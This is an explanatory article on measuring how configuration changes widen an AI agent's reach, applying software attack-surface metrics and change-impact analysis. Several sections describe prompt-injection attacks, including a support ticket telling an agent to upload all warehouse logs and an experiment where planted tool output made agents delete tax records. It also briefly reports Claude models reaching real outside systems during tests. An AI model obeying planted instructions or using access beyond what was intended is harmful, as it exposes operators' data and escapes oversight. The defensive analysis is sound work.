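# Measuring how much a deployment change expands what an AI agent can reach

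## Agents, their configurations and what a change can add

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a named function, such as one that searches a document store or sends an email. Apart from showing text to its user, an agent acts only through its tools, so what it can read, change or send depends on how its operator has set it up. Operators often change that set-up by connecting another service, widening a permission or installing an update. Any of these changes can give an assistant that previously handled only help articles access to a payroll file, even though the model stays the same.

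Two techniques that engineers used for a similar problem in ordinary software, long before there were agents, look useful here. Attack-surface metrics count the parts of a system that an attacker can use to send data in, get data out or cause damage. Before anyone makes a change, change-impact analysis identifies what else it would affect. To apply either technique to an agent, we first need to know what there is to count.

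### The loop, the tools and the credentials

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, traced how four desktop applications let a model use tools. A user types a request into the host, which is the application that runs the model. The host sends the model its standing instructions (the system prompt), the list of available tools and the conversation so far. The model reads the tool descriptions, picks a tool and fills in its arguments. The host runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which either picks another tool or writes the final answer. The model therefore can't open a database or mailbox itself and can only give the host a tool name and arguments to run. Li and Gao found that hosts often run the tool without checking the model's choice.

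Developers used to connect each function to each model by hand. Many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which programs called servers offer tools and data to agents. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and according to its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of the MCP software kits had passed 400 million by July 2026. A server can run on the user's own machine or on someone else's. When a host connects to a server, it requests the server's list of tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, each entry in the list mainly contains a name, a plain-language description, and an input schema that defines the tool's arguments in machine-readable form. The specification gives the example of a tool called get_weather with one required argument, a location.

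Some tools directly modify things outside the model. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 tools in public server repositories. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that make such changes rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage.

Most useful tools also need a credential, such as a password, key or access token, that proves the caller's identity to a service and determines what the service will allow. The credential is usually in the same settings file as the server. For a server on the user's machine, Li and Gao describe an entry that holds the command to start it, the command's arguments and, if needed, environment variables for authentication. The documents a search tool returns depend on its credential, so they can't be predicted from the tool's name. The credential can also determine which tools are available, because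 the Model Context Protocol specification lets a server return only the tools that the caller's permissions cover.

The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, advises that a server's token should give access only to what its tools need. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes looser practice, with keys shared across a whole organisation and servers that typically offer all-or-nothing access to a data source. It also cites GitHub's official server, which exposes more than 90 tools and lists delete_file alongside tools that only fetch pull requests.

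### The configuration and the agent's reach

An agent's configuration is everything around the model: tools, credentials, data sources, memory, prompts, network access and approval rules. People who test agents tend to concentrate on the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of the research and practitioner literature, describes coding agents as "commonly evaluated as models but deployed as systems" and concludes that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system. A configuration change can alter which accounts and files the agent can reach without changing the model's ability, whereas a new model may make the agent more or less skilled but leaves the same accounts and files open to it.

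An agent's reach is the set of actions on resources that it can bring about, directly or through several steps. The unit of reach is the access pair, which is one action on one resource. For example, "read the payroll store" and "delete from the payroll store" are two separate access pairs. An agent that can edit a script that another program runs every night can indirectly bring about whatever that program has permission to do, even if the agent's own tools don't include those actions.

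An agent's reach is what it can do, and a prompt affects only what it is likely to do. Jarmak discusses an incident in which a database and its recovery data both lay within the same reachable area, and observes that a warning in the prompt removes none of an agent's effective capabilities. An instruction such as "never open payroll records" may well make the agent less likely to open them, but it doesn't remove any access pair.

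Operators can also be wrong about how their agents are configured. In September 2026 Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which its Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. Anthropic faulted the models' conduct but also believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

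### Text that can steer the agent

In the loop, tool results go back to the model as text alongside the user's instructions, and the model can't reliably tell information from instructions. Ordinary programs mostly lack this weakness. Untrusted input is any text or data the agent reads that someone outside the operator's control can write, such as a customer's email or a public web page. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in untrusted input, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, includes tool descriptions, uploaded documents and the results that services return among the texts that can carry such instructions.

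Errico and colleagues give the example of a customer who opens a support ticket with instructions for the company's agent. To help debug the problem, the customer writes, the agent should collect all the logs from every data warehouse it can access, compress them and upload them to a certain web address. The customer has no account on any of the company's systems, but the agent does, so if it follows the instructions, the customer in effect gains the use of its access.

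Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, tested how often models follow an instruction planted in a tool's output. The user asked an agent to list some notes and delete one titled "old draft". The tool that listed the notes returned their titles followed by a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. The experiment covered four wordings of the instruction, four software kits for building agents and five low-cost models, with 240 runs per model. One model never deleted the tax records. The other four did so in 479 of their 960 runs, but their individual counts ranged from 10 to 215 out of 240, so the average is a poor guide to any model outside the test. In the configuration where the only safeguard was a label marking the delete tool as destructive, all 180 attempted deletions went through.

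A change can therefore make an agent more dangerous by extending its reach or by exposing it to more untrusted text that might steer it, and these two effects should be counted separately. An agent that can open every file in the company but reads only what trusted staff have written has great reach and little exposure to injection, while one that reads the whole web but can only summarise it for its user has little reach and great exposure. Errico and colleagues use the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world, which lets an attacker extract the private data. Access to private data and outside communication are part of the agent's reach, and untrusted content is part of its input. A product manager can combine all three in an afternoon by connecting an agent to a data warehouse, an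 issue tracker, email and the support desk, and an instruction planted in any one of those systems can then make the agent use the others.

The two counts overlap. Reading is an action, so a tool that brings in outside text adds both an access pair and an untrusted input. A tool that deletes files adds only to reach. Untrusted input can also grow while reach stays the same. For example, if a company lets customers edit its internal wiki, its agents can take the same actions as before, but customers can now write text that the agents read.

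### Tools that switch themselves on

An agent's reach can grow even when its operator hasn't decided to add a tool. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server's tool list may change, and a server that supports change notices should send them to hosts that have asked for them. The host then fetches the new list. According to Errico and colleagues, almost all MCP hosts enable new tools at runtime as servers publish them. If the operator of a remote server adds a delete_repository tool in an update, every connected agent gains it, and no user has to know or approve.

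Errico and colleagues give no sample or count for "almost all", so the statement is best read as the observation of three practitioners. There are firmer figures for the next step, when the agent calls the tool. Yao and colleagues read the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts and agent-building kits and found that 32 have no approval step by default for an ordinary tool call. These are 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 kits. On such a host, once a new tool is in the list, the model can call it without further approval. Seven of the 41 ask the user first. Under the specification, a human should always be able to deny a call, but whoever writes the host is responsible for enforcing this.

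There are reasons to be cautious about the 32. The kits leave approval to the developers who build on them, some of whom will add it. Closed-source products also seem stricter. Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with the applications and found no enforced approval in 60.7% of the pairs. The share fell to 47.5% when they added seven closed-source applications, which they judged from documentation. Defaults may also be unstable. Li and Gao reported in 2025 that the four hosts they studied required confirmation of each call by default, but in 2026 Yao and colleagues listed one of these, the coding assistant Cline, as having no approval step. Either the default changed or the two teams interpreted it differently.

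New tools are common. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared 565 pairs of successive releases from 39 MCP server packages and counted 907 added tools, about 1.6 per pair, though the packages were not a random sample. Users may not notice the additions. Li and Gao found that some hosts display only a server's name, its connection status and an on/off switch. A common way of starting a server also fetches its latest version from the public package registry each time.

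An operator can prevent tools newly added to a server from becoming available automatically. MintMCP, which sells a gateway between agents and servers, has a setting that keeps new tools disabled until an administrator enables them; the alternative setting makes them available to users at once. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a proposed extension to MCP, would go further by having the host keep a list of permitted tools for each server and refuse calls to any others, on the principle that admitting a server does not authorise everything it offers. Without such a control, a log of the operator's own edits will understate how much the agent's reach has grown.

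### A support assistant and four proposed changes

A small invented example can show what the various measures capture. A company runs an agent that uses three tools to help its staff handle customer tickets.

| Tool | Access pair | Who writes the text the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | read the tickets | customers |
| search_docs | read the document store | staff |
| write_note | write to the notes | (nothing to read: staff read the notes) |

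The tool search_docs searches every store its credential can read. At the start, that is one store, which only staff can write to. The assistant therefore has 3 access pairs and 1 untrusted input, the tickets. A hostile customer can already plant instructions in a ticket, which might lead the agent to copy a passage from the document store into a note, or to write a note that misleads whoever opens it. But the notes stay inside the company.

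Four changes are now up for approval. The model is the same in all of them.

Change A adds a tool called send_email, which can write to addresses outside the company. The support team wants the assistant to answer customers directly.

Change B extends the credential behind search_docs so that it can read five staff-written stores, including payroll, instead of one. Perhaps the team wanted answers on billing policy and the company-wide credential was the easiest one to use. No tool changes, and the host sends the model the same list of tools as before.

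Change C adds fetch_web, which retrieves public web pages, so that the assistant can look up the status of outside services. The assistant can then read text written by anyone who can publish a web page.

The supplier of the notes server releases Change D as a routine update. The tool write_note keeps its name and gains one optional argument, webhook_url. A call that fills in this argument sends a copy of the note to a webhook, a web address to which a program posts data automatically. Every call that worked before the update still works. Ameur and colleagues found real updates of this sort, including one that added a webhookUrl argument to an existing tool on the server for Firecrawl, a web-scraping service.

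## How attack surface has been measured in software

Each of the four changes to the support assistant lets the agent do or read something more. None involves a bug, so a list of known flaws would look the same before and after. Attack-surface metrics arose from a similar problem in ordinary software, where companies were spending more on security but had no good way to tell whether a new release was safer than the last one.

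### Counting attack opportunities in Windows

In the early 2000s, people usually measured a system's security by counting bugs in its code or published security bulletins about it. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (2003), Howard, Pincus and Wing objected that bug counts miss undiscovered bugs and treat minor bugs like disastrous ones, while bulletin counts ignore how a particular machine is set up, including whether its owner has installed the patch. They proposed counting attack opportunities instead, meaning features of a running system that attackers are likely to use. This count is specific to one configuration, so it rises when an administrator switches on a service, even if the code hasn't changed.

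The measure is relative. Howard and his co-authors used it to compare versions of one system that faced the same threats, and they warned against scoring Windows and Linux separately to rank one above the other.

Howard, Pincus and Wing described the attack surface along three dimensions. Targets and enablers are the programs and data that an attacker wants to control or uses to carry out the attack. Channels and protocols are the connections into the system and the rules for using them. Access rights determine who may do what. For Windows, they listed 20 features, 17 from Howard's earlier work at Microsoft and three that Pincus and Wing added. These include open sockets (points where a program listens for network traffic), background services, user accounts and files that anyone may change.

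Each instance of a feature adds a weight to the total. An open socket adds 1.0. A named pipe, another kind of connection between programs, adds 0.8, because outsiders generally can't reach one over the internet. A service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights, so the most exposed services add 2.1 each. Access rights affect the total only through weights like these.

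Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server, IIS, scored 598.3, and 395.4 after the researchers applied a security checklist that involved disabling services, removing accounts and tightening permissions. Windows 2000, which came with IIS switched on, scored 342.2, and 305.1 after its own checklist. On Windows Server 2003, enabling IIS barely raised the score. These results agreed with experience, since the Code Red worm had not affected systems locked down in this way. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the features and their weights came from the history of attacks on Windows. Many Windows 2000 users hit by Code Red and a second worm, Nimda, including one of the paper's three authors, did not know they were running IIS, a problem that will be familiar to anyone who runs agents.

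Howard and colleagues had limited trust in their own total because, they wrote, adding sockets to user accounts does not "type check". A system with many open sockets and few accounts can get the same score as one with few sockets and many accounts, although the two are open to different attacks. They thought it more meaningful to compare systems feature by feature. The sum also ignores combinations, so a socket opened by an administrator-level service counts the same as one opened by an ordinary user's program. Still, they imagined a "dial" on a developer's screen that would show whether the latest edit had enlarged or reduced the attack surface. An operator about to connect an agent to another service could use a similar dial.

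### The Manadhata–Wing model

Using Howard's method took expertise like his. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, recall trying it on four versions of Linux. They listed 14 features from public security bulletins but found no systematic way to choose weights, so they gave every feature the same weight. They wanted a definition that would apply to any program and didn't depend on its history of attacks.

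*A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, 2007) models a system as a set of methods, which are the functions in its code. The system's environment has three parts: a user, who represents the attacker; a data store; and all other systems. The model then identifies the parts of the system through which data can pass between the system and its environment.

An entry point is a method that receives data from the environment. A direct entry point receives the data when the attacker or another system calls it, when it reads from the data store, or when it calls another system and gets a result. An indirect entry point gets outside data from another method. In a web server, the function that takes a user's login details is a direct entry point, and the authentication function it passes them to is an indirect one. An exit point is a method that sends data out, directly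 or indirectly, such as a function that writes to a log file.

Channels are the means of connecting to the system, such as sockets. Untrusted data items are stored data that the system and the attacker share, including files, cookies and database records. They matter because an attacker can, for example, write to a file that the system reads later. The attack surface consists of three sets: the entry and exit points (M), the channels (C) and the untrusted data items (I).

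System A has a larger attack surface than system B if A's sets of entry points, channels and data items contain everything in B's sets and at least one more item. The main theorem is that if A's attack surface is larger and the two systems are otherwise alike, every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A, and A has at least one more. A can do everything that B can, so any sequence of events that can happen in B can also happen in A. The extra entry point, channel or data item then makes possible at least one sequence that B can't produce.

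In the theorem, a "potential attack" is any sequence of events in which the system takes in or sends out data, including an ordinary login. The theorem also assumes that both systems face the same attacker in the same environment. The model leaves out that attacker's skill, tools and computing power, so the attack surface is the same for an amateur as for a government agency. A developer can therefore measure it from the design alone, without guessing who will attack. But the theorem doesn't show how many of the added potential attacks a real attacker could use.

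It also cannot rank two systems that each have something the other lacks. This limits its use for choosing between products, but it matters less for a change that only adds things, because the new configuration contains the old one.

A bare count treats every resource alike, so the model weights each one by a damage potential-effort ratio. Damage potential is how much harm an attacker could do by using the resource, and effort is the work of getting the access rights to use it. A method's damage potential depends on its privilege, because an attacker who takes over a method can do whatever that method is allowed to do. A channel's depends on its protocol, and a data item's on its type, since a file can carry executable code, unlike some other items. The person doing the measurement ranks the levels and assigns them numbers. If one privilege level allows three times the damage of another,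 its number should be three times as large. Manadhata and Wing admit that the choice of numbers is subjective and that they can't automate it.

The model produces a total each for methods, channels and data items, and never adds them together. An administrator worried about an intruder taking over the machine can look at the methods total, and one worried about stored files can look at the data total.

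The model's arithmetic comes from risk analysis, where the risk from a set of events is the sum of each event's probability times its consequence. Here the probability would be the chance that a method contains an exploitable flaw. Nobody can estimate that chance well, so Manadhata and colleagues set it to 1 for every method, which assumes that each one has a flaw, discovered or not.

They warn that a large measurement does not imply many vulnerabilities, because the calculation is based on assumed flaws. A carefully written program that exposes many functions can have a larger attack surface but fewer actual flaws than a badly written program that exposes only one. A larger measurement means that if flaws exist, an attacker is likely to exploit them with less effort and do more damage. Researchers have separately used security bulletins and patches to test whether the totals correlate with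 reported vulnerabilities.

The totals can also mislead when risk is concentrated in one entry point. A system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, gets a larger total than a system with one entry point whose ratio is 999, although the first is intuitively safer. According to the paper that describes the model, the metric is for comparing similar systems, which aren't expected to contain such extremes. An agent's configuration can easily contain them, for instance when ten tools look things up and an eleventh can run any command on the machine.

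### Two FTP servers compared

The best-documented use of the model is a comparison of two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD 1.2.10 and Wu-FTPD 2.6.2. Manadhata, Wing and colleagues published the first version in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Two FTP Daemons* (2006), and Manadhata, Tan and colleagues corrected and extended it in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (2007).

They searched the code for direct entry and exit points. A function counted as a direct entry point if it called one of a list of standard C functions that take in data, and as a direct exit point if it called one that sends data out. They found the channels and files by watching the programs run. No tool they knew of could trace data from one function to the next, so they left out indirect entry and exit points for both servers, which makes the totals underestimates.

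The table shows the calculation for ProFTPD's methods. "Root" is the administrator account, with full control of the server, and "proftpd" is an account that can read every file on it. The numbers in brackets are the values the researchers assigned.

| Privilege of the method | Access an attacker needs | Entry and exit points | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| root (5) | root (5) | 16 | 5/5 | 16.0 |
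| root (5) | logged-in user (3) | 25 | 5/3 | 41.7 |
| root (5) | no login (1) | 27 | 5/1 | 135.0 |
| proftpd (4) | logged-in user (3) | 10 | 4/3 | 13.3 |
| proftpd (4) | no login (1) | 19 | 4/1 | 76.0 |
| proftpd (4) | anonymous user (1) | 10 | 4/1 | 40.0 |

The contributions add up to 322.0, but the published total is 312.99. The working in the 2006 paper gives 321.9, so two digits were probably transposed. The error doesn't affect the ranking. Wu-FTPD's total is 392.33, and about half of it (195) comes from 39 entry and exit points that run as root and need no login.

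| | Methods | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |

ProFTPD comes out safer on methods, Wu-FTPD slightly safer on data, and the two tie on channels. The data result depends on the weights. An item open to everyone counts five times as much as one that only root can use, and ProFTPD has 12 items open to everyone, against 9 for Wu-FTPD. An unweighted count would favour ProFTPD, with 42 items to Wu-FTPD's 44. The researchers counted each file as two items, one for reading and one for writing.

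The choice of weights can reverse a ranking as well as correct it. Manadhata and colleagues kept the order of the privilege and access levels but varied the size of the steps between them. With steps of 2 between privilege levels and 17 between access levels, ProFTPD scored 349.7 on methods and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With steps of 17 and 6, ProFTPD scored 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1,672.1, so ProFTPD now ranked as the riskier server instead of the safer one. The researchers advise medium-sized steps for privilege, so that neither privilege nor access rights dominates the score. In a parallel comparison of two mail servers, the one with far more entry and exit points scored higher under almost any choice of numbers. Small differences between totals therefore deserve little trust, and a single configuration change will often make only a small difference.

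### Scores for web applications and source code

*Quantifying the Attack Surface of a Web Application* (Heumann, Keller and Türpe, 2010) adapted the original method for testers who can't see the source code. A tester uses every function of a web application and records 22 features, such as file uploads, cookies and scripts loaded from other sites. Each feature has a weight based on the researchers' own estimate of its importance. The overall score is the length of the vector formed by the 22 numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares).

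The metric's maximum score is 60.79. Two simple websites scored 14.63 and 16.83, three document-management systems scored between 16.98 and 21.34, and the music site last.fm scored 35.74. The simple sites and the document systems scored close together because the metric mostly records whether a feature is present, rather than how much of it there is. Heumann and colleagues call the single score a "lossy compression" and recommend comparing the vectors themselves. They also found that a banner ad had raised last.fm's score by opening many connections to other sites. An outside party had therefore enlarged the measured surface without any action by the site's developers, and the supplier of a tool server can do much the same to an agent.

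Rajbhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems*, kept the ratio of damage to effort but applied it to weaknesses in the code. Their program finds these with a standard code scanner and looks up each type in public vulnerability databases. Damage is a score for the possible consequences multiplied by a score for severity. Effort is based on how hard it was to exploit related vulnerabilities in the past. The program adds up the ratios and divides the total by 300, the value for a single worst-case weakness.

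They describe the result as a score from 0 to 1, but the formula doesn't cap it at 1, and two different worst-case weaknesses would give 2. In their tests, a project of about 356,000 lines scored 0.021, and a 250-line project they had deliberately filled with weaknesses scored 0.04. They consider it a strength that the score doesn't simply rise with code size. However, the score measures known flaws, which Howard, Pincus and Wing set out to avoid counting. A new tool with clean code would add nothing to it, whatever the tool could do, so the score would miss any increase in what an agent can reach through that tool.

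### What carries over to an agent

Most elements of the Manadhata–Wing model have a recognisable counterpart in an agent's configuration.

| In software | In an agent | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | A tool whose results the agent reads | read_ticket, search_docs |
| Exit point | A tool that changes something or sends data out | write_note, and send_email after Change A |
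| Channel | A connection to a tool server or outside service | The links to the tickets, documents and notes |
| Untrusted data item | Stored text that an outsider can write and the agent later reads | The tickets |
| Privilege (damage potential) | What the tool's credential permits | One document store, or five after Change B |
| Access rights (effort) | What an outsider needs in order to put text in front of the agent | The ability to open a ticket, or to publish a web page after Change C |

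Research on agents supports the emphasis on tools that read. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) sorted 74 papers on attacks by the route the attacks used. Among routes specific to agents, tool responses were the most common, with 24 papers, and retrieved documents appeared in 17. These figures show where researchers have looked, which may differ from where attackers succeed. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also lists memory that the agent can write to as a separate attack surface, because a planted instruction can survive there from one session to the next.

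The table applies the 2007 definitions loosely. Read strictly, they make every tool both an entry point and an exit point, because each call sends arguments to another system and gets a result back. Counting tools that way would only double their number. To learn anything from the count, an operator has to ask who can write the results and who can read the arguments.

The example also shows how much a plain count can miss. Change A adds an exit point and Change C adds an entry point. Change B adds neither, so it affects the measurement only if someone notices that search_docs now has a more powerful credential and raises the damage potential assigned to it. After Change D, the assistant still has three tools with the same names, but one can now send text out of the company.

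A harder problem is what an entry point accepts. An attack on ordinary software usually exploits a mistake in the code, such as a function that doesn't check the length of its input, and the developer can fix the mistake. An agent's entry point accepts any text in any language, and the agent has to read that text to work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *prompt injection is not sql injection*, suggests viewing prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can persuade to misuse its own authority. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) likewise assumes that the underlying systems work correctly and locates the risk in how the agent uses them.

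The older model's assumption that every method has a flaw suits agents better than it suited software. It was a precaution for FTP servers, but for agents an equivalent assumption has experimental support. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise operators to assume that an agent's model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Under this assumption, the measure treats a model that rarely obeys planted instructions like one that usually does, which is tolerable when comparing two configurations of the same model but not when choosing between models.

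The agent's freedom to choose its tools is a bigger problem. In an ordinary program, the code fixes which function can pass data to which, and an analyst with good enough analysis tools could trace the routes. An agent has no fixed routes. *PACE* (2026) describes how outside text enters the same context that produces the agent's actions, so what arrives through one tool can end up in any other.

This undermines how the model assigns damage potential. An attacker who takes over a function in an FTP server gains that function's privilege, but one who manipulates the support assistant through a ticket can use every tool the assistant has, even though read_ticket itself can only read. The damage potential of an entry point therefore depends on the rest of the configuration, and adding a tool anywhere can raise it.

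Separate totals can't capture dangerous combinations such as the lethal trifecta, and *ToolGuardian* (2026) also treats such combinations as a distinct threat. If an agent has five untrusted inputs and four tools that can send data out, the separate counts add up to nine, but there are 20 ways to pair an input with a sending tool. A fifth sending tool would add one to the total and five to the number of pairs. Manadhata and colleagues anticipated a related problem in 2007, when they planned to look for the conditions under which joining two systems is safe, meaning that the measurement of the whole is no greater than the sum of its parts. An agent that can pass anything from any tool to any other is unlikely to meet those conditions.

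Effort is the element that transfers worst to agents. In the FTP comparison, it meant acquiring access rights, which could be ranked because becoming root is harder than logging in, and logging in is harder than connecting anonymously. Access rights still affect effort when the target is an agent, since it is harder to plant text in a document that only staff can edit than on a public web page. But once the text reaches the agent, the attacker still has to get the agent to obey it, and access rights don't affect that. Writing a sentence to attack the agent takes almost no effort, and whether it works depends on the wording, the model and chance.

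Experimenters have had to measure effort in other ways. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), which tested four agents, used tries and tokens. It counted an attack as successful if it worked within three tries, because a model may react differently to the same text each time. Against the model GPT-5.5, an attempt to extract another user's data failed within the token budget, a limit on how much text the models could process. The number of tries or tokens an attack needs doesn't have much to do with the support assistant's permissions, and it can change with the next model. Attackers can also easily repeat an attempt. If a planted instruction works 30% of the time and the tries are independent, it will work at least once in three tries about 66% of the time.

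An operator could assign the attacker's effort the same value everywhere, which would leave damage potential as the only weight. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), which proposes hiding tools that an agent doesn't need at a given step, does roughly this. Its weighted attack surface adds up a risk penalty for each tool the agent can see, with no term for effort.

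## Recording a configuration and finding what a change affects

To work out how much a change adds, an operator needs a record of the agent's configuration before and after the change to compare. An agent's configuration is rarely all in one place. The support assistant gets its tool list from its servers, the document system controls what its search credential can open, and the host enforces its approval rules. A saved copy of the host's settings file could easily miss two of the four proposed changes, because an administrator can make Change B entirely within the document system and Change D comes from the supplier of the notes server.

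### What the record has to hold

Software engineers call this kind of record-keeping configuration management. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) adapts it to agents. Every part that influences the agent's behaviour, such as a prompt, tool, model or policy, becomes a configuration item with its own identity. Editing an item creates a new revision and leaves the old one intact. Each revision has a digest, a short code computed from its content, which changes with any edit. A release baseline is a fixed list of exact revisions, from which anyone can later reconstruct the configuration.

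The revisions have to be exact because an entry such as "notes server, latest version" can refer to different software from one week to the next, and Change D would leave that entry as it was. The record needs each tool's full definition as well as its digest, because a new digest would show that write_note had changed, but not that the tool could now send text out of the company. For a credential, the record needs the permissions rather than the secret, and the operator has to look them up again each time because an administrator can widen them without issuing a new key.

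For the support assistant, a sufficient record would look roughly like this.

| Part of the configuration | What to record | Proposed changes that alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Server version; each tool's name, description and arguments | A, C, D |
| Credentials | The account behind each tool and its current permissions | B, and A if email needs a new account |
| Data sources | Each source and who can write to it | B, C |
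| Network access | The outside addresses that the tools can contact | A, C, D |
| Memory, prompts and approval rules | The full text or settings | None |

Quessadda-Vial keeps the configuration separate from observations of the running agent. Two runs of the same agent can differ because the model makes different choices, but analyzing the same baseline always gives the same answer. Without this consistency, some of the difference between two measurements would be due to chance.

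Some of the record may still depend on what people declare about the system. Quessadda-Vial wrote programs to extract configurations from three agent-building kits. LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK expose the links between their parts directly, but CrewAI works out some of them only while it runs, so the program for CrewAI takes those from separately declared information. ACM labels each property as extracted, declared, approximated or unsupported, so a reviewer can at least see which ones to doubt.

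### Following the links from a changed item

Change-impact analysis comes from software maintenance, where changing one function can break others that rely on it. Shawn Bohner and Robert Arnold collected the early work in their 1996 book *Software Change Impact Analysis*. They defined the task as identifying the potential consequences of a change, or estimating what else must be modified to make it.

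The basic method uses a dependency graph, in which a link runs from each item to every item that depends on it directly. The steps are:

1. Put the changed item in the affected set and on a list of items to check.
2. Take an item off the list and find everything that depends on it directly.
3. Add whichever of these are new to both the affected set and the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

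No item joins the list twice, so the process always ends, even if some items depend on each other in a circle.

Tracing Change B starts with the search credential. The tool search_docs depends on the credential, the assistant depends on search_docs, and the notes depend on the assistant, which writes them. If a script also compiles the notes into a weekly summary for managers, the summary joins the affected set, because payroll figures could now appear in it. A reviewer who looked only at the credential's direct dependents would have stopped at search_docs.

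The affected set shows which parts to examine again, but its size doesn't measure how far the agent's reach has grown. If the team later cut the credential back from five document stores to one, the method would return the same items. The operator has to compare the permissions before and after the change to find out how much access it added.

The affected set is often too large, because an item can depend on a changed one without being altered by it. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026) addresses this for Java programs by computing an initial set from the code, then having a language model refine it using the bug report that prompted the change. The problem is worse with an agent, because anything it reads can influence anything it does. A change to almost any part therefore affects the agent and everything that uses its output, so the method may do little to narrow the affected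 set within a single agent. It is more useful for a company with many agents, because it can show which of them share the credential that Change B widens.

The set can also be too small. Seedat (2026), in *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts*, notes that programs that follow links miss related items when no recorded link joins them, while programs that compare wording miss affected items that share no vocabulary with the change. Seedat's prototype both follows links and compares wording. In five scenarios on a payment system, it recovered items that one of the methods alone missed, though Seedat offers this only as an illustration. Among agents, the unrecorded link might be a shared folder that one agent writes to and another reads, where neither agent's settings mention the other.

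### Indirect effects in a small test

ACM extends the basic method by giving each link a type, which determines whether an impact crosses it. A "blocking" link passes the impact on and can restrict the use of the affected item until someone reassesses it. A "warning" link passes the impact on as a notice, and an "informational" link only records the dependency. An item starts as unaffected and can move up to "changed directly" or "affected through another item", but never back down. Quessadda-Vial proves that the process therefore always ends with the same result, whatever order a program checks the items in. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of links.

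To see how much a shallower check would miss, Quessadda-Vial built a configuration of 13 items and 18 relations and changed a language model that several of the items shared. ACM found nine affected items. A check that went only one level deep found six and missed three workflows that depended on the model through an intermediate item. An exhaustive manual check also found all nine but took ten inspections, while ACM took one query.

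Quessadda-Vial designed this configuration to contain an indirect dependency, so the missing third doesn't show how much a one-level check would miss in a real company. In a separate experiment with 11 items and 13 relations, replacing the model affected five items, and smaller changes affected two. The results matched the expected answers exactly, but those answers came from the same project, and nobody outside it checked them. ACM doesn't yet cover MCP or long-term memory management, so an operator whose agents use MCP would have to add the servers and their tool lists as items.

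### AgentRiskBOM

A dependency graph shows which parts rely on which, but a reviewer also needs to know what the agent has permission to do. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose a standard record of these permissions. They model it on the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components so that its users can check for known flaws. A software bill of materials might show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent can send an external email without approval.

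An AgentRiskBOM file has ten groups of fields:

- the agent's identity, including its owner, purpose and version
- the model and its provider
- prompts, stored as digests, and the rules for changing them
- tools, with their permissions, side effects and a risk tier
- memory and data sources, with the sensitivity of the data and how long the agent keeps it
- the software that runs the agent, including its network access and any sandbox
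- autonomy, approval rules and an emergency stop
- links to other agents, such as delegation and shared memory
- logs
- provenance, meaning who or what produced the record, and when

An operator can mark a field as unknown, which makes it possible to complete the record without disclosing private prompts or passwords.

Dutta and Moharir filled in the record for 13 open-source agents, including the coding assistants Aider and Cline and the general-purpose agent AutoGPT. All the records passed the format check. The researchers also compared AgentRiskBOM with three existing kinds of bill of materials on 16 features that they chose themselves. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, and the others scored between 1 and 2, but most of the features concern agents, which the older formats were never meant to describe.

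In the test most relevant to measuring change, Dutta and Moharir applied up to three randomly chosen edits to each record, such as adding a tool, widening a permission, raising the level of autonomy, switching off logging or removing an approval step. Their comparison program found all 33 edits and classified each correctly.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because once a permission has its own field, any program that compares two files field by field will detect a new value there. The test does confirm that the program works and that the format has a place for each kind of edit. Dutta and Moharir don't report a false-alarm rate, so the result doesn't show how often the program would flag harmless edits for review. They also edited the records, not the agents. In a real deployment the agent changes first, and a person or a program then has to update the record.

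AgentRiskBOM also produces a risk score out of 100. The formula has six inputs: autonomy, the highest risk tier among the tools, data sensitivity, exposure to the outside world, memory persistence, and governance weaknesses such as missing approval steps or overbroad credentials. The mean score was 53.5, and AutoGPT had the highest, 71.0. Because the formula uses only the highest tool tier, adding a second tool in that tier doesn't change this input. The file comparison would still show the new tool, so it is a better guide to what a change has added.

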